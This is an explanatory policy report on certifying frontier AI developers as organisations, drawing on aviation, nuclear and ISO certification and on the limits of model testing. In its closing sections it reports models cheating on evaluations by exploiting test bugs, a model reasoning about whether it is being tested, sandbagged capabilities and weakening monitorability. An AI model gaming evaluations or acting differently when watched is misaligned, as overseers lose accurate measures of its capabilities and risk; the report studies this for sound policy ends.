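# Certifying frontier AI developers as organisations instead of certifying their models

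## What it means to certify an organisation instead of a model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments and customers want some assurance that these models are safe enough to use. Other industries provide such assurance through certification, in which an outside body examines a product, system or organisation and formally states that it meets set requirements. Some writers propose certifying the AI company rather than the model, though the model is the more obvious thing to examine. The certifier would examine the company's processes, competence and safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety when it conflicts with other aims. These writers argue that nobody can yet check whether a model meets a safety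 requirement, and they point to nuclear power and aviation, where the state has long licensed or approved organisations.

### Who does what in certification

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. Other forms include testing, inspection and audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary, allows almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including a product, design, process, person or organisation. But only a body that is independent of the provider, and has no interest as a user of the object, can issue a certificate in the proper sense. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration, and a buyer that checks a supplier carries out a second-party assessment.

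A standard-setter writes the requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" gets its certificate from a certification body, often a private firm, which audits the company and decides whether to certify it. ISO advises applicants to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one. The advice is sensible, but the arrangement is awkward because the applicant chooses its own auditor and normally pays it.

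An accreditation body attests that certification bodies are competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021). The Forum linked national accreditation bodies until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation has taken over its role.

A regulator may legally require a certificate issued by another body, or it may examine the organisation itself, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a regulator protecting the public counts as a representative of users, so its approval is not, strictly speaking, a certification, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no word for it. Ordinary usage doesn't make this distinction, and "organisational certificate" is a convenient name for any licence, approval or certificate that an organisation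 receives for how it works.

A certificate applies only to the products, sites, systems and activities in its scope. To keep it valid, the issuing body repeats the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder stops meeting the requirements. Between assessments, the holder's practice may drift, meaning that it moves away from what the auditors saw while the certificate remains in force. Drift is the main worry about certifying organisations.

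### A certified kettle from a certified factory

The CE mark on an electric kettle is the manufacturer's own declaration that the kettle meets the legal minimum for sale in the EU, according to *Small electrical accessories*, a British Standards Institution guide for manufacturers. But British law requires an approved outside body to pass every standard British plug.

A kettle maker that wants independent support for its own claims about the product can apply for the Kitemark, BSI's voluntary mark. Under the procedure in BSI's *Electrical Appliance Testing and Certification Guide* (2025), the maker submits products for testing against the relevant standards, typically the BS EN 60335 series for household appliances, and opens its factory to inspectors who assess the quality system. For plugs, sockets and similar accessories, BSI typically tests a sample of three and then makes two to four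 return visits a year.

Nobody tests the particular kettle in the shop. The buyer infers that it is safe because a few kettles of this type passed testing and the factory makes kettles that match them. Each finding is weak evidence alone, because a factory can make kettles that differ from the ones tested, or consistently reproduce a poor design.

ISO 9001 certificates supply only the second finding. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, not for its products. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation pursues some aim, here quality. Customers can expect a certified firm to meet customer and legal requirements consistently, though not every time, but the product itself is not certified. The promise of consistency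 therefore depends on product requirements that somebody else has written, and for kettles these exist in detail.

### Four kinds of certificate compared

| Kind | What the examiner looks at | Who decides | What the holder may then do | What withdrawal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | The thing itself: samples or a design, against technical requirements | A certification body or a regulator | Sell under a mark, or build to the approved design | The mark, or the right to go on making that design |
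| Management-system certificate | Policies, roles, procedures and records | A certification body | Advertise the certificate and bid for contracts that ask for it | Reputation and some customers; the business stays lawful |
| Organisation approval | Whether a firm has the competence, staff and procedures to design, make or maintain aircraft | An aviation regulator | Use stated privileges, such as approving minor design changes itself | The privileges, and any business that depends on them |
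| Licence | Whether an organisation can carry on a dangerous activity safely | A state regulator | Do what the law otherwise forbids | The activity itself |

Aviation certifies both products and organisations. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, after engineers have inspected and flown prototypes, and a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build that design consistently. The production certificate is the organisational one, and it reduces the checking needed for each aircraft. Its holder can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each one "without further showing" (FAA's *Production Certificates*). A manufacturer without a production certificate has to present every finished aircraft for inspection, which the FAA generally offers for only six months after it issues the type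 certificate. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.163 Privileges* gives holders of British production approvals the same privilege in the same words.

In Europe, organisational approval also covers aircraft design. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects design firms to show that they have the right organisation, procedures, competencies and resources. An approved firm may then sign off minor changes to an aircraft itself. If a change needs new proof of compliance, somebody independent within the firm must first check that proof. In a related arrangement called delegation, a firm's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf.

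Nuclear licensing puts more weight on the organisation. British law prohibits anyone from operating a reactor without a site licence, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* sets out. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the licence goes to a named company that has shown adequate organisational capability. The company cannot transfer it, and a change of ownership means relicensing the site. One of the 36 standard licence conditions covers organisational capability, and ONR applies it to work at corporate headquarters as well as on the site.

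Aviation and nuclear regulators do not rely on certifying the organisation alone. Only a firm that holds a type certificate, or rights to one, can apply for an American production certificate. ONR can license a company before seeing the full safety report on the reactor, but the company needs that report before safety-related construction may start. A regulator that certified an AI developer without an accepted product standard would rely more on its assessment of the organisation than aviation or nuclear regulators do.

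### What "the model" is, and why it is awkward to certify

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, a very large file of numbers. The numbers start out random, and training on huge quantities of data adjusts them until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Users interact with a larger system built around the weights. The developer adds safeguards, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests and filters on inputs and outputs. It also connects tools, such as web search and code execution. Other software gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and may run many copies at once.

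These parts change separately. A developer can loosen a filter without changing the weights, or give last year's weights a tool that lets a chatbot act on a computer. If the weights are public, anyone can download and modify them, as Smith (2024) observes of Meta's Llama models in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which framed much of the early debate, recommended repeating risk assessments after release because new enhancement techniques can change the risk of a model already in use.

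Kettle designs change too, and certifiers retest them when a modification is large enough. An AI certifier doing the same would have to specify which bundle the certificate covers and which changes void it. Aviation regulators sort design changes into minor and major ones, which works because engineers can usually predict what a change to an aircraft will do. Changes to a model are harder to sort because their effects are harder to predict.

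Certifying a model also requires something to test it against. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found no robust, comprehensive set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and in early 2024 Smith wrote that even leading developers were discovering new capabilities and safety problems after release. Developers and governments have built many more tests since. Much of the case for certifying companies depends on whether any of these tests could support a certificate, which is a question for the experimental evidence.

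Some models never reach a market. A developer may use them only inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and a certificate required only at the point of sale would miss this use. Anderljung and colleagues noted early on that staff use models before release, which blurs the line between developing and deploying them; that a company may keep a model to itself and sell only what the model helps it invent; and that a thief can take the weights before any release. Each of these risks depends on how the company behaves, regardless of what a test of the finished product would show.

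### From licences for models to rules for developers

The 2023 proposals did not sharply separate the model from its maker. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, research institutes, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted safety standards, reporting to government and some means of enforcement. The means included a licence to deploy a frontier model, similar to drug approval, and possibly another to develop one. They would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for the systems of the day. Nearly all their examples of what a development licence might require concern the company: security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They mention in a footnote that one could "license either the activity or the entity", but do not elaborate.

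In the same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework for advanced models. Smith described how licences might apply to each stage of the work. Microsoft might hold one for its data centres, and OpenAI might hold one to train a model there and another to release it.

Others thought this premature. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in the summer of 2023, listed licences to train among the ideas that were hard to implement, because risk management for frontier AI was immature, agencies lacked the capacity and developers might design their way around the rules. They doubted that training compute, though easy to measure, would work for long as the only test of what to regulate. They compared it to the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones. They preferred to start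 with a registry of large models.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, and to derivatives on which a third party had spent $10 million or more. Although these thresholds were based on the model, the duties fell on developers and their suppliers of computing power. The bill required them to adopt safeguards and policies against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state Board of Frontier Models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, read most of this as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it, which is close to what an auditor of management systems checks.

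Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, questioned whether cost and computation should set the threshold and warned that a law confined to the largest models could falsely reassure the public. He also objected, as Fortune (2024) reported, that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them, and he asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li for advice on later legislation. His objections concern what should trigger the bill's duties and leave open whether the developer is the right party to bear them.

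From 2025, AI governance efforts began to target developers themselves. That year, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation, in which duties are triggered by the company as a whole and apply to it regardless of its particular products. California then enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework stating which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. A White House accord of September 2026 also targets developers, and several of them are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.

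### The question and the evidence that bears on it

If a frontier developer holds an organisational certificate, can an outsider learn anything reliable from it about how the company works on an ordinary day? What would the certifier have to do differently for the outsider to learn more?

Experiments on models are relevant because the case for certifying the company is weaker if testing its models is enough. The written rules of nuclear and aviation regulators set out what a firm must demonstrate to be approved, but they are poor evidence of what it does after inspectors leave. Case reports on approved firms whose practice decayed are better evidence of that. They can trace the decline step by step, though they cannot show how common it is. Statistical studies compare certified and uncertified firms, and must account for the fact that well-run firms are probably more likely to seek certificates.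 The most direct evidence, which is also the newest, comes from the certificates AI companies hold, their conduct when something went wrong, and their first dealings with laws and agreements written for them.

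## The argument for certifying the developer, and the objections in principle

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating the AI company itself. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing it, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is at Yale. The paper covers regulation in general and doesn't propose a certificate, but the case for certifying developers rests largely on its argument.

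### Why model triggers go out of date

A law about dangerous AI needs a test that decides who has to comply. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to them because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, compute gives a fair indication of a model's capabilities, and so of its risks. The US executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the same paper, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

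Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to reason before it replies. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also do better when they have longer to reason about a question, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computing.

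Even the amount of computing used to train a model is open to dispute. When legislators first wrote these thresholds, about 99% of it went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 later stages of training took perhaps 10 to 20%. It is unclear whether the total should include computing spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that crashed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether a model trained with less computing than the threshold should be covered if it uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have too many possible answers. Different states could choose different ones, and developers would have a reason to favour whichever kept their models under the threshold.

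Evidence for this part of the argument comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in December 2026 on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credits better algorithms. According to the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure does not come from leaving out the later stages of training. A commenter there fairly cautioned that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26 operations.

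California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same threshold, as Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. On Kaplan's figures, most of a leading developer's new models would then fall outside the definition. The developer itself stays covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, so the law is already partly entity-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such hybrids and regard them as a sensible intermediate step.

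Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations may bring in companies that nobody meant to regulate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to that threshold in a safety bill Anthropic drafted because he expects it to cover start-ups eventually. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Kaplan's figures placed most of the year's Claude models more than ten times below Sacks's estimate, so a threshold of 10^26 misses much of what a leading developer makes.

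Limits based on other properties of models might work better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan considers loss useful for research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored much lower, at 137 against 149. The test set-ups differed, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but loss clearly doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

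Maldonado proposes a more serious alternative that would keep the model as the trigger, define that trigger by dangerous capabilities and have a government centre update the definition regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators have the expertise to do this. They also warn that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought new duties. Certifiers could likewise discourage a company from recording its own failures by punishing it for each one.

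### Risks that belong to the company

Some risks do not come from any model's properties, so even a perfect model trigger would miss them, as would an inspector who examined only the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine three developers that create such risks. One guards a powerful training method badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Another fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages the systems that keep its research safe. A third quietly abolishes an internal check meant to prevent such failures.

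Internal deployment raises similar problems. If a developer sets a powerful model to trading on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One might be a capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data, while a weaker one has the data but can do little with it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may pose as much danger as a single large one, though each took little compute to train. These are all thought experiments, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not estimate how likely any of them is, but the examples do establish that a model certificate would leave gaps.

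Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reach a similar view from the auditor's side. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so even sound tests of a model cannot show whether the company is safe. They want auditors to look at internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's more than 40 authors, so the agreement is not fully independent.

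Leicht adds in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules miss internal deployment and may also fail in a race, because a desperate developer can break them and accept the consequences. Leicht would direct policy at the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it. But a desperate developer could break rules for companies too, unless they carried a penalty it would not accept, such as losing permission to operate.

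Some properties of a company as a whole, rather than of any single model, are already measurable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

### Banks, drugs and a billion-dollar trigger

American law regulates drugs mainly product by product and banks largely as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the difference makes sense. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a pill has shipped, the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new attacks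 and a flaw in one of a developer's systems can spread to the others.

The analogy fits best when a developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time. A model whose weights are public is closer to the shipped pill, because the developer no longer controls it. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to models with unpublished weights, partly for this reason. Banking supervisors can also use capital ratios to measure much of a bank's safety, but no equivalent exists for AI developers.

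Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest an illustrative trigger that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could change the figure or count only spending on compute. The advantage is that spending is easier for a generalist regulator to follow than model design, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

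A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic elsewhere, for instance through common-control tests in banking, and an attempt would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous capabilities spread to many developers with smaller budgets. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

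Not all supporters of company-level oversight want a spending trigger. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier as systems whose capabilities are no more than a year behind the best, because capability relates more directly to risk. The trigger doesn't determine what a regulator examines, so a regulator could use a capability test to decide which companies to inspect and then inspect the whole company.

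### From a trigger to a certificate

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a trigger for regulation and a general focus on the company, but don't specify what duties developers should have. The lightest rules would only require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they find. The strictest would have government supervise developers as closely as it does nuclear plants. An intermediate law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

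A certificate would also need requirements specific enough that a company could fail them, an outside examiner with enough access to detect a failure, and a verdict with consequences that matter to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a system that meets part of this need. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, at one of four levels of assurance.

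The argument for entity-based regulation supports disclosure better than it supports certification. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation partly because experts disagree about which properties of AI are dangerous and how to measure them, and they see its main task, for now, as reducing that uncertainty. Disclosure suits that task well. Certifying a developer's practices as adequate presupposes that somebody knows what adequate practice is. A certifier could instead certify only that the company follows its own published safety framework. That finding would be easier to defend, but outsiders would learn little from it if the framework were weak.

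### What an outsider has to believe

Anyone who treats a developer's certificate as evidence that its models are safe relies on four claims:

1. The requirements are adequate: they cover the right activities and demand good practice.
2. The company's practice met them at the time of the audit.
3. Its practice still meets them.
4. Practice of this kind yields safe models.

All four have to hold. If an outsider gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%.

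Auditors need a meaningful set of standards to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues say. The rules for nuclear operators and aviation firms show how detailed such standards can become. The contents of ISO/IEC 42001 and the other standards for which AI developers already hold certificates show how close AI has come to that level of detail.

An auditor can judge whether practice met the requirements only from what it could see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would a certifier's. Boeing's history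 under delegation is relevant here, as is the record of what auditors examined before certifying AI developers.

A developer's practices can also change after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues think some findings about AI systems may become misleading within days or weeks. The best evidence on such changes comes from nuclear licensees whose standards declined while they kept their licences, and from how AI developers have behaved between outside reviews.

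The claim that good practice leads to safe models is the hardest part of the argument to check. Experiments on models provide direct evidence about it, and statistical studies of other industries provide indirect evidence.

### How much a pass is worth

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of developers meet the requirements in practice and that 95% of those developers pass the audit. The value of the certificate then depends on how many of the developers that don't meet the requirements also pass.

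Suppose that of 1,000 developers, 700 are adequate and 300 are not. A lenient auditor passes 665 of the adequate developers and 180 (60%) of the inadequate ones, issuing 845 certificates in total. The chance that a certified developer is adequate is then 665 out of 845, or about 79%. An outsider who would have guessed 70% without any audit learns only a little from the certificate.

A stricter auditor passes only 10% of the inadequate developers, or 30 of them. The total falls to 695 certificates, of which 665 go to adequate developers, so the chance that a holder is adequate rises to about 96%. Passing more of the adequate developers makes almost no difference by comparison. If the lenient auditor passed all of them instead of 95%, the chance would still be about 80%.

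Changes at developers after certification can undo this gain. If one in ten of the adequate certificate holders falls below the requirements within a year, and none of the inadequate ones improves, the share of certificate holders that are adequate drops from 96% to 86% with the strict auditor. With the lenient auditor it drops from 79% to 71%, which is close to the outsider's first guess.

Nobody can measure these pass rates directly for frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, which is too few for reliable percentages, and an auditor would also need an independent way to tell which were inadequate. Outsiders have to judge from indirect signs, such as how much access the auditor had and whether it has ever refused anyone a certificate. If every applicant gets a certificate, they may all be good, but the certificate cannot help a customer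 choose between them.

### Objections

A company can follow an excellent process and still produce a dangerous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. If that is right, a certifier could hold every developer to the industry's best practice and still certify companies that are building unsafe models.

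Defenders can reply that a good process includes knowing when to stop, so the requirements could forbid a developer to train or deploy a model unless it has shown that the model is safe enough. This helps, but it brings back the problem of testing models, which certifying the company was supposed to avoid. The objection is also stronger for some risks than for others. Good security practice reduces theft and sabotage fairly directly, but nobody knows which practices reliably prevent a highly capable model from deceiving its developer. An organisational certificate is therefore more believable as assurance against the company-level risks that a model test would miss than as a substitute for that test.

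Certificates may also favour incumbents. Audits and paperwork cost a large company proportionately less, and established developers often help write the rules. Sacks makes this complaint about Anthropic's bill, although, according to 24/7 Wall St., he accepts that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A high spending trigger would nearly meet that condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it would spare start-ups and let scarce regulators focus on the companies that matter. But it would not help a challenger that had just passed the billion-dollar threshold and was competing with companies that had years of practice at passing audits.

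Having no audits also puts careful developers at a competitive disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues point out that careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones and spend less. Audits could correct this by letting buyers tell them apart, but only if careless developers often fail. With the lenient auditor in the example, more than half of the careless developers would hold the same certificate as the careful ones.

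Another difficulty is that one certificate would cover very different models. A developer may take great care over its flagship chatbot and much less over a specialised model or an internal research system. Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in not having to define where one model ends and another begins. Under their proposal, a developer would report regularly on everything it trains, stores or deploys, and would separately disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. Covering the whole company works well for reporting, because a report can describe each system individually. A single pass or fail for the company hides the differences between systems, which is an abstraction error in the other direction. A certifier could reduce the problem by listing the covered systems in the certificate's scope and sampling obscure systems as well as famous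 ones.

Finally, some people would rather regulate the uses of AI than its makers. A hospital knows more than a model developer about what can go wrong on a ward, and many harms depend on context. For this reason, Maldonado assigns discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws about use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such laws have a place, but deny that they can address frontier risks. If training has produced a model that deceives people, its users will rarely be able to detect the deception and may be its victims.

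They also dispute the claim that regulating use is less burdensome. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. This is a good argument against the bill but a weaker one against use-based rules in general, since a legislature could write a narrower definition. The argument about hidden flaws is harder to answer, because a hospital cannot inspect how a model it rents was trained.

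## Experiments on models: what tests can and cannot establish

The case for certifying developers starts from the premise that nobody can yet check a model against a safety requirement. A test that could support a product certificate needs four things: a requirement specific enough that a product can fail it, a quantity that a tester can measure, a method that actually measures that quantity, and a product that stays the same after the test. An electric kettle meets all four conditions, because the standard limits its leakage current, a meter measures that current in milliamps, and the kettles in the shop have the same wiring as the sample. Frontier models fall short on all four, though by different amounts.

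### Requirements that a model could fail

Developers have written some requirements themselves. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, sets a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI. Evaluators can argue about whether a model has reached that threshold, but there is no agreed measurement that would settle it.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, have a similar weakness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example.

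A standards committee could choose a definition, but it might choose one that is easy to test. Some current proposals would have outside bodies certify models against specific claims. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly built scheme could miss the most consequential risks. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

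### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known measure of what AI models can do is the time horizon, devised by METR. METR gives a model software tasks that people have also done, and finds the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

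The time a task takes humans is easy to understand, but it is an uneven measure of how difficult the task is for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

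Time-horizon estimates are also less precise for the most capable models. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had forbidden models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model complied.

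METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), which should raise the ceiling on what its tests can measure. But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

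### Tests that measure something else

If two tests measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropping eight benchmarks because of formatting problems or because the scores barely separated the models. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content, many pairs gave rankings with a correlation near or below zero, so a model near the top of one refusal test could easily be in the middle of another.

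Some tests appear to measure something other than what they are named for. The accuracy score on BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model, yet it tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer may be that the passage does not give enough information. A model can get these wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish the two. Whether two tests used the same scoring format was also a better predictor of their agreement than whether they covered the same concept.

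Safety may have several independent parts, in which case good tests of different parts should disagree. This is a fair defence of the tests, and Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But it leaves a certifier with no single score to put on a certificate.

Bean and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, only about 53% offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. However, they reviewed academic work published up to 2024, and specialist evaluators are now more careful.

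### GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a careful evaluator can fail to get a usable number. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

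| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities.

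METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The inference seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

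Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. AISI reads the records of all its published capability evaluations by hand, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Careful checking can therefore keep cheating from invalidating a test, but it takes time, which evaluators rarely have just before a release.

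### Weak testers and unfamiliar users

A test score can be too high because of cheating or too low because of a weak tester. Models do better with good prompts, suitable tools, more time to reason and extra training on the task. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out that an ordinary test, which only feeds the model inputs and observes its outputs, gives a lower bound on capability. Safety arguments usually need an upper bound, because a developer wants to say that its model cannot do something dangerous.

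Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine aspects of a test set-up, such as tools and reasoning mode. If the tester gets 90% of the possible performance on each, and the losses multiply, the test shows 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what the model can do. In reality the losses interact, and strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another. But *Frontier Lag* also cites earlier METR work in which, on certain tasks, elicitation made more difference than the model version.

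Published results often omit the details readers need to judge this. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. These were academic papers, not developers' release tests, but a certificate based on a paper that omits this setting would not identify the configuration that passed.

Behaviour in a test may also differ from behaviour in use. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment, so its good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Monitoring models in use may not make up for this, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models also respond to who the user seems to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*,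 describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and varied the user's stated identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company, though the average effect was small.

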